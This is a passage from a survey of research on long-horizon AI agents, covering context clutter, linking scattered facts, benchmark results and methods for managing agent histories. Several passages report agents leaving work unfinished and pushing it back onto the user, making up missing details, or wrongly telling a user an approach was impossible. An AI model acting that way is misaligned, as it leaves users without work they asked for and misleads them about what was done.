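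*Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) offers another explanation for such failures. Web agents typically read the entire structure of a page at every step, often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens, even when they only need to fill in an email address next. This is a plausible source of clutter in ordinary use, but it can't explain the decline that Chung and colleagues measured, because the inserted steps left out the page contents and agents read the current page whether their history was long or short.

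Before each step, Chung and colleagues had the model summarize whatever in its history was relevant to the current task, and added the summary to the context. This modestly raised success rates at 150,000 tokens for Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. One agent had been looping on an inserted task, and with the summary it returned to the right task and finished. In a few other cases the summary contained the right information, but the agent ignored it and continued with the wrong task.

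### Very long outputs and whole projects

A single large tool result can cause problems. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks in 32 applications. When a tool returned more than 100,000 characters, the harness cut the result at that point and let the agent search the rest page by page. This happened in roughly 15 to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. The tasks involved were often simple, such as comparing prices, but they may have differed from the other tasks in more than output length.

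Agents in the Tool Decathlon also left work unfinished. One had to copy 116 software tasks into a tracker but copied only 91. Another had to analyse hit songs for every year of the 1940s but stopped after 1940 and told the user to repeat the steps for the other nine years.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 32 longer projects, with 138 tasks in total, in which each task builds on the one before. In one project, an agent writes a board game and then adds features to it in four further tasks. The often-quoted averages of a million tokens and 90 tool calls are per project, not per task, and they don't mean that the agent had a million tokens in its context. GPT-5.2, which had the highest score (56.5%), used 3.4 million tokens over 89 rounds of tool calls, an average of about 38,000 per round.

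The harness made a large difference for some models. On ten of the projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% with the researchers' own harness and 71.3% with Anthropic's. On LOCA-bench, Anthropic's agent framework lowered the same model's score from 34.0% to 26.7%. The model started many helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, and later made up some of the missing details. A harness that suits software projects may therefore lower scores on a task that mainly requires careful reading.

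### Length, clutter, changing state and difficulty

LOCA-bench keeps the wording of a task constant as the context grows, but the amount of work can grow too. For example, more courses can mean more exams to find and enter. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error on each exam would complete a schedule of 20 exams without error in 82% of attempts and a schedule of 100 in 37%, even if the longer context did no harm. The steep declines in the first table therefore reflect both context length and task difficulty.

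Chung and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of clutter, because the second part of each task is the same whatever they insert before it. The comparison with no inserted records is less controlled, since the agent then doesn't have to navigate back from another website. *Folio* (2026) uses a similar design with more demanding work. It gives an agent 15 LOCA-bench tasks in a single session, so later tasks start with the history of earlier ones.

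*Context Language Models* (2026) tests an agent's skill at managing its context separately from its skill at the task. To do this, it gives the agent its input step by step, with detailed instructions on how to do the task and use the available tools for managing context. One of its tests checks which important lines are still in the context, word for word, at the end.

AgencyBench gives the most weight to changing state, since an agent has to work with files that it wrote and altered. But its projects differ in length, difficulty and subject all at once, so we can't tell which of these caused a low score. Fang and colleagues can ask precise questions about a changing state, but the model only reads about the changes instead of making them.

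None of these tests isolates linking. To do that, researchers could keep the environment and the task the same and change only how far apart two necessary facts are, or how clearly one points to the other.

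## Whether better linking makes better agents

Training experiments give better evidence than model comparisons about whether improving a model's linking alone would help it complete more long tasks. Researchers can change one model's training and see what happens to its work as an agent. Comparing the scores of different models is the easiest method, but it can't show whether better linking caused the better results.

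### How general ability can raise both scores

A larger model with better training data tends to do better at almost everything, including finding facts in long texts and repairing software. Linking scores and agent scores can therefore rise together even if neither ability affects the other.

If general ability has a correlation of 0.8 with both linking scores and agent scores, and nothing else connects those scores, then in a simple linear model they will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. In this case, training a model on linking exercises would not improve its agent performance, despite the correlation.

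A weak correlation is also hard to interpret. If one company trains its models heavily on programming and another on long documents, the first may have better agents and the second better linking scores, even if linking helps both companies' agents.

### Ten models in General AgentBench

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, compared ten models on both kinds of test. Their agent test, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The coding tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported faults in real software, and Terminal-Bench, in which it uses a command line. The search tasks come from BrowseComp, which has questions about hard-to-find facts, and WebVoyager, which covers everyday websites. The reasoning tasks come from MathHay, which requires calculations with figures scattered through long documents.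 The tool-use tasks come from Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Bench, in which an agent must combine many tools.

In the specialised setting, an agent has only the tools meant for its kind of task. In the general setting, it has 301 tools and must work out which it needs. The table shows average scores in both settings and each model's average on three fixed-text tests: LongBench, MRCR and HELMET, a broad collection that includes writing summaries and answering with citations.

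| Model | Fixed-text tests | Agent, specialised | Agent, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 44.4 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.6 | 41.5 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.2 | 36.6 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.8 | 36.4 | 32.6 |
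| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.8 | 32.9 | 29.7 |

All ten models did worse in the general setting, with relative drops ranging from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The longer context created by the extra tools seems to be a minor cause, at least for tool use. When Li and colleagues cut the tool descriptions from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%. Choosing the wrong tool may matter more. About 40% of the same model's tool calls on Tau2-Bench, and half of those on WebVoyager, went to tools from other kinds of task. Using such tools sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5's WebVoyager score rose from 45.0% to 56.9% in the general setting because some of the extra tools were better at finding information than a plain web search.

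### What happens when agents work for longer

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents do better if they keep going. Whenever one of five models tried to finish, the researchers told it to continue until its context reached a set size, usually between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Scores typically rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-235B's search score rose from 5.1% at 64,000 tokens to 20.1% at 112,000, then slipped to 18.1% at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score fell from the start, dropping from 48.9% to 30.3%. Summarising the history before each turn made little difference. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, but they still eventually declined.

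Li and colleagues conclude that the accumulated history eventually overwhelms the agent. Their experiment is only weak evidence of poor linking, though, because an agent that already has the right answer can lose it when it is forced to continue. They also started a new run for every context size, so chance alone made some tasks switch between success and failure.

Agents given four separate attempts at a task often produced a correct result but failed to pick it out, another weakness that has little to do with linking. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced at least one correct result on 81% of tool-use tasks, but majority voting selected a correct one on only 67%.

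### How weak the correlation is

Li and colleagues report that fixed-text scores correlate only weakly with agent scores, but their method was unusual. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they took the absolute differences in fixed-text score and in agent score, then correlated the two sets.

An absolute difference doesn't show which model did better. If agent scores fell by one point for every point that fixed-text scores rose, this method would give a perfect positive correlation. The method also makes real relationships look weaker. For normally distributed scores, it would turn an ordinary correlation of 0.46 into about 0.19.

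The Pearson correlation between the averages in the table is 0.69 in the specialised setting and 0.46 in the general one. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the general setting runs from −0.24 to 0.84. Leaving out just GPT-5 lowers the two correlations to 0.55 and 0.21. The data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one, and even a strong relationship could be due to the models' general ability.

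The individual tests are more informative than the averages. In the specialised setting, MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell identical requests apart, has a correlation of 0.80 with MathHay, as expected, since MathHay is itself close to a fixed-text test. In the general setting the correlation is only 0.18, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro's MathHay score fell from 61.3% to 24.0%. Evidently, a model can be good at using long documents but lose much of that advantage when it also has to deal with hundreds of tools.

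MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell identical requests apart (the third of eight from the fourth, for example), has almost no correlation with SWE-bench Verified in either setting (about −0.1). The two Claude models were the best at repairing software but scored only 33% and 36% on MRCR, so the ability it tests doesn't explain their skill at repair.

### Exercises made from agent records

Training one model in several ways avoids much of this problem, since every version starts with the same general ability. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, did this with Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. They turned records of real agent work into three kinds of exercise:

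- Retrieval: reproduce one particular search result or file from a long record that contains similar ones.
- Multi-document questions: answer from evidence in different parts of a record. For example, the model has to find which functions handle two kinds of login in one file, then look up their web addresses in another.
- State tracking: give the contents of a file after a series of edits, or say which edit introduced a certain line.

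The multi-document questions are the closest to linking, although some also require counting or comparing. Peng and colleagues trained the model on 10 billion tokens of exercises and 30 billion tokens of other text, then fine-tuned it on ordinary examples of agent work. One control skipped the first stage and was only fine-tuned. A second control was also trained on 40 billion tokens, but with raw agent records in place of the exercises.

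The model trained on all three kinds of exercise did better than the first control on ten of twelve agent benchmarks, the same on one and slightly worse on BrowseComp (11.8% against 12.5%). Its largest gains were in coding. It solved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against the control's 42.1%, and 36.4% of SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder repairs, against 24.2%. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters gained more on SWE-bench Verified, going from 36.5% to 51.1%.

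The second control changes the conclusion. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's scores on four of the benchmarks. FinSearchComp tests financial research, and SkillsBench tests whether agents can apply written procedures.

| Training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FinSearchComp | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 24.2 | 35.1 | 6.5 |
| Raw agent records | 53.6 | 35.9 | 40.9 | 9.3 |
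| Retrieval exercises | 50.9 | 32.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| Multi-document questions | 52.1 | 35.1 | 42.7 | 6.9 |
| State tracking | 53.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 12.0 |
| All three kinds | 54.4 | 36.4 | 43.5 | 11.1 |

Raw records produced 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained on SWE-bench Verified. The remaining 0.8 points equal four of the benchmark's 500 tasks. No single kind of exercise beat raw records on either software benchmark, and the retrieval exercises did clearly worse. Most of the improvement in coding came from the additional agent records and other text, and there is little sign that the linking exercises added anything.

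The exercises helped more with search and tool use. The full mixture beat raw records by 2.7 points on FinSearchComp and 1.9 on SkillsBench. The multi-document questions alone beat raw records by 2.9 points on MCP-Atlas, a test of combining tools over several steps. But these gains are small compared with the effects of other changes in the same experiment. One more pass through the fine-tuning data raised the full mixture's BrowseComp score from 11.8% to 14.7%, more than the gap between any two of the exercise-trained versions on that benchmark.

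The exercises also came with worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model. The raw records did not have these solutions, so some of the gain may come from imitating the stronger model.

Peng and colleagues also replaced part of the fine-tuning data with ACC, another collection of questions made from agent records. The model's score on GraphWalks, the test of following connections through a graph, rose from 24.1 to 30.6, and its SWE-bench Pro score rose by 3 points. But its BrowseComp score fell from 12.5% to 10.2%, so a model that gets better at following links in a text doesn't always get better at searching the web.

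### How often chance would produce the same correlations

Peng and colleagues also looked for connections between particular skills and kinds of agent work. After fine-tuning, they ranked five versions of the model on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.72 between MRCR and BrowseComp, and 0.70 between SWE-bench Verified and CorpusQA, which requires comparisons and statistics across many documents. GraphWalks and MCP-Atlas also correlated at 0.70. MRCR correlated negatively with both software benchmarks.

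Five versions are very few. The formula for a rank correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of versions. For n = 5 this becomes 1 − D/20, so ρ is at least 0.70 when D is 6 or less. Five versions can come in 120 different orders, and 14 of these meet the condition. If two benchmarks had nothing to do with each other, a correlation of 0.70 or more would therefore still occur 14 times in 120, or about 12% of the time. The 0.72 must involve a tie, because only multiples of 0.1 are possible without one. With one tie, chance would produce a value at least that high 1 time in 12.

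The experiment also had six long-text benchmarks and twelve agent benchmarks, or 72 possible pairs. If the benchmarks in every pair were unrelated and no scores were tied, about eight pairs would still have a correlation of 0.70 or higher by chance, and about eight more would have one of −0.70 or lower.

An earlier comparison by Peng and colleagues, based on four training settings, found a perfect correlation of 1.00 between gains on a retrieval task from RULER and gains on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. Four settings can be ranked in 24 orders, so two rankings would match perfectly by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4%. The result would carry some weight if this were the only pair compared, but other pairs were also examined, which makes a chance match more likely. Peng and colleagues call the result exploratory, and none of these correlations is good evidence of a connection between specific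 skills.

### Reinforcement learning on long texts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to train linking more directly in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, using reinforcement learning on about 14,000 questions about long texts. Some questions involve loosely related information. For instance, the model might read that Alice loves the texture of salmon and then have to answer who enjoys eating fish. Others require the model to compare facts about several people, follow a chain of relationships, or solve a maths problem whose numbers are scattered through a story.

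This training raised the average score of AgentCPM-Explore, a web-search agent with only 4 billion parameters, from 45.6 to 54.6 on seven long-text benchmarks. Its score also rose from 66.1% to 70.9% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and from 27% to 34% on BrowseComp. The training questions involved no live web searches, so what the agent learned from reading seems to have helped it search.

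The samples are small, however. Xu and colleagues used 127 questions from GAIA and 100 from BrowseComp, so the gains amount to six and seven questions, respectively. A question also counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The average score across attempts rose only from 17.3% to 19.7% on BrowseComp, although it rose by 5.3 points on GAIA.

The more serious limitation is the lack of a control group. Xu and colleagues compared the agent with itself before the extra training, not with a copy that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, such as short maths problems. That training might also have made the agent more careful or persistent. DeepSeek-V3.2 also summarised each web page before the agent saw it, so a stronger model did part of the reading. Xu and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

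Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, varied the amount of training instead. They gave a model with 1.2 billion parameters up to about 100 billion tokens of training on long texts, saved copies along the way, and fine-tuned each copy as an agent in the same way. Copies with more long-text training generally did better at search and tool use, though the scores fluctuated. This is consistent with the ability to use long texts helping agents. But extra training of any kind might have had the same effect, and Qiao and colleagues did not compare these copies with ones trained on the same number of extra tokens from short texts.

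### A skill that models learned without becoming better agents

In the best-controlled experiment, which is also one of the most cautionary, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise which evidence supports an answer (*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*). The model is given a bug report, its solution and two nearly identical agent records, and has to choose the record that supports the solution. Both records come from the same version of the same program and involve the same function or class, so the choice may depend on a few lines.

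ContextRL adds a small reward for this choice to ordinary reinforcement learning on software tasks. The control had the same total number of training examples, all of them software tasks. ContextRL raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 28.0% to 30.2% for a model already specialised in coding, and from 6.2% to 7.0% for a general one. Both models also improved on LongBench v2, by 2.6 and 1.4 points. The gains are modest, but extra data can't easily explain them.

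Xu and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of using the same pairs of records. In one, they fine-tuned the models to choose the right record, then ran the reinforcement learning. The models learned the skill very well, but the coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 6.4% and the general model's to zero. Practicing one-word answers probably damaged the habits a model needs for a long series of actions. In the other, they mixed the pairs into the reinforcement learning as ordinary questions. The models barely learned to choose the right record, and their scores hardly changed (27.6% and 5.6%).

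The two failures show that a model can become much better at picking out evidence and much worse as an agent. They don't show that the skill is useless, because in one case the training did other damage and in the other the models didn't acquire the skill. Xu and colleagues describe the skill as necessary but not sufficient. "Not sufficient" is well supported, but "necessary" is doubtful, since the control solved 28.0% of the software tasks without having learned the skill.

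Cause and effect may also run the other way, with practice as an agent raising a model's scores on long-text tests. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model with a small context window that learned to work in a simple agent harness from examples by Claude models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The paper reports that this model then matched a leading model with a million-token window on long-text tests. Perhaps it improved because it learned to look things up in stages instead of relying on a single reading.

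### Search, coding and tool use

The case that linking helps agents is strongest for search. A BrowseComp question often describes its answer through several clues on different pages, so the task is largely one of joining facts. The reinforcement learning on long texts helped with such questions, and the multi-document exercises gave the highest BrowseComp score of any version in the main TrajLong comparison. But the ACC questions lowered the BrowseComp score, and the full TrajLong mixture lowered it very slightly. Linking probably helps a search agent once it has found the right pages, but finding them also depends on what it chooses to search for.

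In coding, keeping track of changes seems more useful than retrieving exact passages. State tracking was the best single kind of exercise on both software benchmarks, and retrieval was the worst. A coding agent can usually reopen a file or search for a name, so it has less need to reproduce old text from memory, but it does need to know which of its edits still apply. Searching helps less in the billing repair than in many software tasks, because the agent can't search for the Norwegian rule until it suspects that the rule exists. A benchmark made up mostly of faults that an agent can trace by name would barely show an improvement in linking information that the agent doesn't know to search for.

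For tool use, the multi-document questions helped most on MCP-Atlas, where the result of one tool often determines how to use the next. State tracking helped most on SkillsBench. Both results are plausible, but each is based on a difference of about three points from raw records. General AgentBench also suggests that choosing the right tool can matter more than remembering what earlier tools returned.

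### From small models to the largest

The agents in these training experiments had 1.2 to 30 billion parameters, and most failed more than half of their tasks. There are good reasons to expect a different effect in the strongest models of late 2026.

The effect could be smaller, because those models can already do much of what the exercises teach. When tested on choosing between two similar records, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were reliable, whereas Qwen3-8B did little better than chance. GPT-6 Astra already scores close to the maximum on MRCR. A small model may become a better agent by learning to notice obvious evidence, but a model that already notices it can't improve that way.

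The benefit could also be larger for more capable agents. Small agents often fail because they write faulty code or give up early, which better linking can't fix. An agent that rarely makes such mistakes and works for days has far more old information to connect, so missed connections could cause a greater share of its remaining failures. Chung and colleagues' web-agent experiment shows that unrelated history can ruin an agent's performance on a task it could otherwise do, but the agents it tested are also out of date.

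To settle whether better linking makes better agents, a developer would need to train two versions of a leading model on equal budgets, one with extra practice in linking loosely related facts, and repeat each training run several times to measure the effect of chance. Only a few companies could afford this.

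## Managing a history that outgrows the context window

A long history becomes expensive well before it fills the context window. The harness sends the whole context at every step, so if each step adds t tokens, the model reads t tokens at the first step, 2t at the second, and so on. Over n steps the total is

t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1) / 2

With 200 steps of 1,000 tokens, the final context is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 20.1 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple that total.

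### What caching changes

Later text can't change a token's keys and values, so a provider can store them and skip most of the work when the same text is sent again at the next step. In the prices Fox and colleagues list for Anthropic's models, a token read from this cache costs a tenth as much as an ordinary input token, and storing a new one for an hour costs twice as much as an ordinary one. If the harness stores each new step once, the 200 steps cost as much as about 2.4 million ordinary tokens. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $10 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5. At that price, the steps cost $24 instead of $201, leaving aside the higher price of output. The cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

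The cache helps only while the beginning of the context stays the same. If the harness deletes or rewrites something, the provider has to process everything after that point again. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, for example, clearing old reasoning invalidates the cache from where the clearing occurs.

Shortening the history therefore cuts the cost by less than it cuts the number of tokens read. If the harness replaced the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps, the model would read about 6 million tokens instead of 20.1 million. But Fox and colleagues saw little saving when they made OpenAI's coding agent Codex shorten its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. GPT-5.5's input fell from 46.4 million tokens per game to 24.3 million, while the billed cost fell only from the equivalent of 7.1 million ordinary tokens to 6.9 million. Less of the input came from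 the cache, and the agent wrote about twice as much.

### Clearing and compaction

The simplest way to shorten a history is to clear old tool results. For example, the harness can delete the contents of a file the agent opened 100 steps ago but keep the record that the agent opened it. Clearing needs no extra call to the model, and the agent can usually open the file again. In the billing example, however, clearing would remove the closing rule for Norwegian accounts and leave only the name of an old notes file. The failed test gives the agent no reason to reopen that file.

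When Anthropic launched its version of clearing, it reported a 29% improvement on an internal test of search agents, or 39% when combined with a note-keeping tool. In a web search test with 100 turns, clearing reduced token use by 84%. Search may be a favourable case, since many of the pages an agent opens turn out to be useless. But *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites a similar result for software. On SWE-bench Verified, hiding old tool results worked as well as summarizing the history, at about the same cost.

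In compaction, the harness has a model summarize the context once it reaches a certain size. The coding agent Pi requests a summary under fixed headings: the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. The summary keeps the broad course of the work but loses most exact values and any fact the model treats as unimportant.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on compaction in their own agents. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends it for long conversations and for tasks whose heavy tool use may exceed the context window. Developers can have Anthropic's servers compact the history automatically. AWS's *Compaction*, the equivalent guide for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, lists a newer version of this mechanism from September 2026. Anthropic also states that its coding agent, Claude Code, combines compaction with two memory systems that persist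 between sessions. Woolford and Suzuki report that after a compaction, Claude Code adds a message with a warning that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full transcript.

OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, and Tirmazi and colleagues used it to describe how such agents work. Codex keeps the full transcript in storage but continues from a compacted version, which is a summary. The next compaction starts from that summary plus whatever has happened since. Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI do the same. Summarizing the full history again at every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, reducing 800,000 tokens to a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

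Repeated compaction makes the loss of detail worse. If a minor fact had a 70% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, its chance of surviving four would be 24%. (In practice, a fact that makes it into one summary may be more likely to make it into the next.)

Compacting at better times could help a little. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns to compact when it finishes a stage of its work, instead of waiting for the window to fill. Its pass rate dropped when the researchers ignored its requests to compact. But according to *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026), an agent's recent activity only modestly predicts whether compaction will do harm.

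### A summary comes before the question

The main difficulty is choosing what to keep before knowing what the agent will need. Woolford and Suzuki call a summary "a prediction about the session's future needs". Suppose the harness compacts the billing agent's history at step 250. The summary will probably contain the goal, the files that the agent has changed and the current late fee. It may also mention the long-repaired fault in "invoices dated 30 April", which is obviously about invoices. It will probably omit the rule about Norwegian accounts, which the agent read only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a shortened history may omit rare constraints because they appeared only once or took up few tokens. At step 300, the agent could then have the distractor in its context but not the rule it needs.

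Tirmazi and colleagues model this difficulty mathematically as a communication problem. One party holds the history and sends a single message of limited length. The other then receives a question and must answer it using only the message. They prove that the smallest summary needed to answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is as long as the shortest such message. Results from the theory of communication therefore apply directly to compaction. For example, if a history contains 10,000 independent yes-or-no facts and the question could be about any of them, a summary that never leads to a wrong answer needs at least 10,000 bits. With fewer bits, two different histories would have to share a summary.

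In Schnabel and colleagues' model of attention, the language model could still attend to a few individual tokens, which was enough to find a stated fact. After compaction it can't attend to the original tokens, so the summary has to contain every fact the question might be about.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items. They told it in advance that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. Even so, the answers after compaction were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors at the same size, and a control experiment showed that the loss occurred during compaction. The test is extreme, since prose is a poor way to store a long list and a sensible agent would save the list in a file.

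A summary can also lose a conclusion the agent has already reached. Woolford and Suzuki found such a case in an ordinary coding session with Qwen3.8-27B. A user asked why text copied from a terminal contained unwanted line breaks, and wanted a fix. The agent found a way to do what the user had asked, but its first compaction came before it had built anything. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. It had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the summarizing model.

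The researchers then restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also compared three ways of compacting, with 35 runs each. Their own method keeps all of the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, and removes tool results and reasoning. It preserved the plan about twice as often as either Pi's summary or a popular add-on that also trims the record by fixed rules. This is a single case, and the researchers designed the winning method, but the same advantage appeared with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Evidently, much of what the agent had decided could still be recovered from its earlier words and actions.

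### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also write what it considers important in files, which survive every compaction and can be reread later. These notes can hold exact values that a summary would lose, but as with a summary, the agent has to predict what it will need. Notes still helped in one of Fox and colleagues' experiments, where an agent without a log of its past actions scored 24.0% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its files, and 19.9% when the researchers erased them after every call.

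The harness can postpone part of the decision about what to keep in context by storing earlier steps in a searchable external memory. At each new step, it retrieves the few stored steps that most resemble the current situation. It usually measures resemblance with embedding vectors, so a search based on the failed test is likely to miss the Norwegian note.

*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of retrieval with other methods on office work, everyday apps and customer support, using Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models. Agents that received the latest step and four retrieved ones completed 41% of tasks on average, compared with 62% for agents with the full history and 59% for agents with the last five steps. The retrieval agents may have done badly partly because they were guaranteed to see only one recent step.

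CarryOn learns what to retrieve. The agent keeps a very short record of what it has done and what remains, and the harness stores everything else in small pieces, such as single database records. Before each step, a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters scores every old piece based on the task and the latest result, and the harness puts the highest-scoring ones into the context. The researchers trained this model on successful runs, where they could see which earlier evidence the agent went on to use.

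Agents with CarryOn completed 75.7% of tasks, 13.3 percentage points more than with the full history and 6.7 points more than with the best competing method. Depending on the benchmark, 31 to 49% of the selected pieces of history were at least ten steps old. In one task, an agent looked up its coworkers' accounts at step 9 and needed them at step 33 to pay them.

Learned selection accounts for only part of the gain. On the everyday apps, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 79.8% of tasks with the full method and 76.2% when the harness filled the same space with the most recent pieces, a difference of six tasks out of 168 in a single run. Removing the short record of progress had a larger effect, lowering the score to 66.1%. These tasks apparently depend more on knowing what remains to be done than on recovering old facts.

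CarryOn could help in the billing example because it selects again at every step. The error message alone might not bring back the Norwegian note. But once the agent has looked up customer 4417, the latest result contains the country code NO, so the note should score higher.

### Sub-agents and context folding

A main agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which starts with a fresh context. The sub-agent does the reading and returns only a report, so the dozens of pages that turned out to be useless never enter the main agent's context.

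A sub-agent's report also leaves out anything outside its assignment. If the billing agent had sent a sub-agent to find the tax-rounding rules in the old notes, the report would have contained those rules, but the closing rule would have been lost when the sub-agent's context was discarded. Links between material read by two sub-agents can also be missed, because neither has access to what the other has read.

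*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits the loss by giving the reports a fixed form, with findings, evidence, sources and remaining gaps. On 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, DeepSeek-V4 answered 61.3% correctly with this system and 56.6% with its full history. The gain came from the hardest third of the questions, where the score rose from 14% to 30%. Dividing up the work requires a model that can write good assignments, and the weaker Qwen3-32B scored lower with HyMem (25.3%) than with its full history (32.0%).

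Context folding is a variant in which the main agent decides when to branch off for a subtask. When the branch finishes, its outcome replaces all the steps that led to it. A detail from a folded branch is as hard to recover as one from a discarded sub-agent, unless the harness saves the original steps.

### Programs that search the full record

Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed in 2025, keep the long text outside the context as a variable in a program, so there is no need to decide in advance what to keep. The model writes code to search the text or extract a section, and can pass a section to another language model call. Only the results enter the context.

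PRO-LONG and Scroll apply this idea to an agent's own history. In PRO-LONG, the harness adds every observation, action and outcome to a text file, which the agent searches with ordinary programming tools. Scroll, by Lin and colleagues, numbers every event and stores it permanently. When the context gets too long, Scroll's harness first replaces old tool results with pointers to the stored originals. It then replaces whole stretches of history with short headlines that the agent wrote at the time, each with the number of the original event. As headlines accumulate, the harness merges the older ones.

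Keeping the full record with PRO-LONG raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score of three leading models by 18 percentage points over the same coding agents without a log. Scores on this benchmark depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The gain depended on the tools the agent had for using the log. An agent that could only read the file scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%. In NetHack, GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon five times, and its best game scored 24.5% on average with PRO-LONG and 13.5% without it.

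Game logs are well suited to this method, because every entry has the same form and an agent can easily list, for example, all the actions that changed its score. Conversations are less regular. Like LongMemEval, BEAM consists of questions about past conversations. Some questions in both require evidence from several sessions or the latest version of a fact that has changed. With Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll answered 94.8% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when the history contained about 115,000 tokens, and 89.6% when it contained about 1.5 million. The longest histories in BEAM contain 10 million tokens, which is more than any current leading model can read at once. Scroll scored 73.1% on these, while the best published score for another memory system was 68.0%. (The systems used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

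A version of Scroll that summarized each conversation and discarded the original scored 19.9% on the same BEAM histories. Many of the questions depend on the conversation's exact wording, which a summary written in advance rarely preserves.

Linking scattered information remains difficult even with the full record. On BEAM's questions about several conversations, Scroll scored 21.9%, and the best of the three other systems with published results scored 26.1%. Lin and colleagues found that Scroll's searches were often too narrow and missed part of the evidence. As the history grew, accuracy on LongMemEval fell from 88.0% to 81.2% on questions that needed information from several sessions, but stayed close to 100% on questions about a single statement by the user.

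One of Scroll's failures closely resembles the billing example. A user asked how to map out the route for an upcoming trip. They had said several times, much earlier, that they wanted to avoid tolls. The agent assumed the question was about which mapping app the user preferred. It ran 14 searches, none of which contained "toll", "avoid" or "cost". One result mentioned a route that avoids tolls, but the agent didn't follow it up, and its answer scored zero.

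Scroll's headlines are meant to help in such cases by showing the agent what it can no longer see. Removing them lowered the overall BEAM score by only 1.8 points, but lowered the score on questions about users' preferences from 89.1% to 74.9%. They would probably help the billing agent less, because the headline for step 12 would describe the tax rounding it was working on at the time.

### Comparisons on the same model

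A method's effect is easiest to see when the model stays the same. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven methods on three sets of difficult search questions. The first two columns of the table show average accuracy. For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, the other columns show the average number of tool calls, how often the model gave up or gave a wrong answer it was unsure of, and how often it ran out of turns.

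| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3.5 | Accuracy, GLM-4.7 | Tool calls | Gave up or unsure and wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 |
| Summary every ten turns | 60.7 | 58.2 | 53.7 | 1.8 | 38.4 |
| Summary when stuck | 59.3 | 60.3 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 37.0 |
| Clear all but the last tool result at a set length | 60.3 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
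| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 60.1 | 59.9 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
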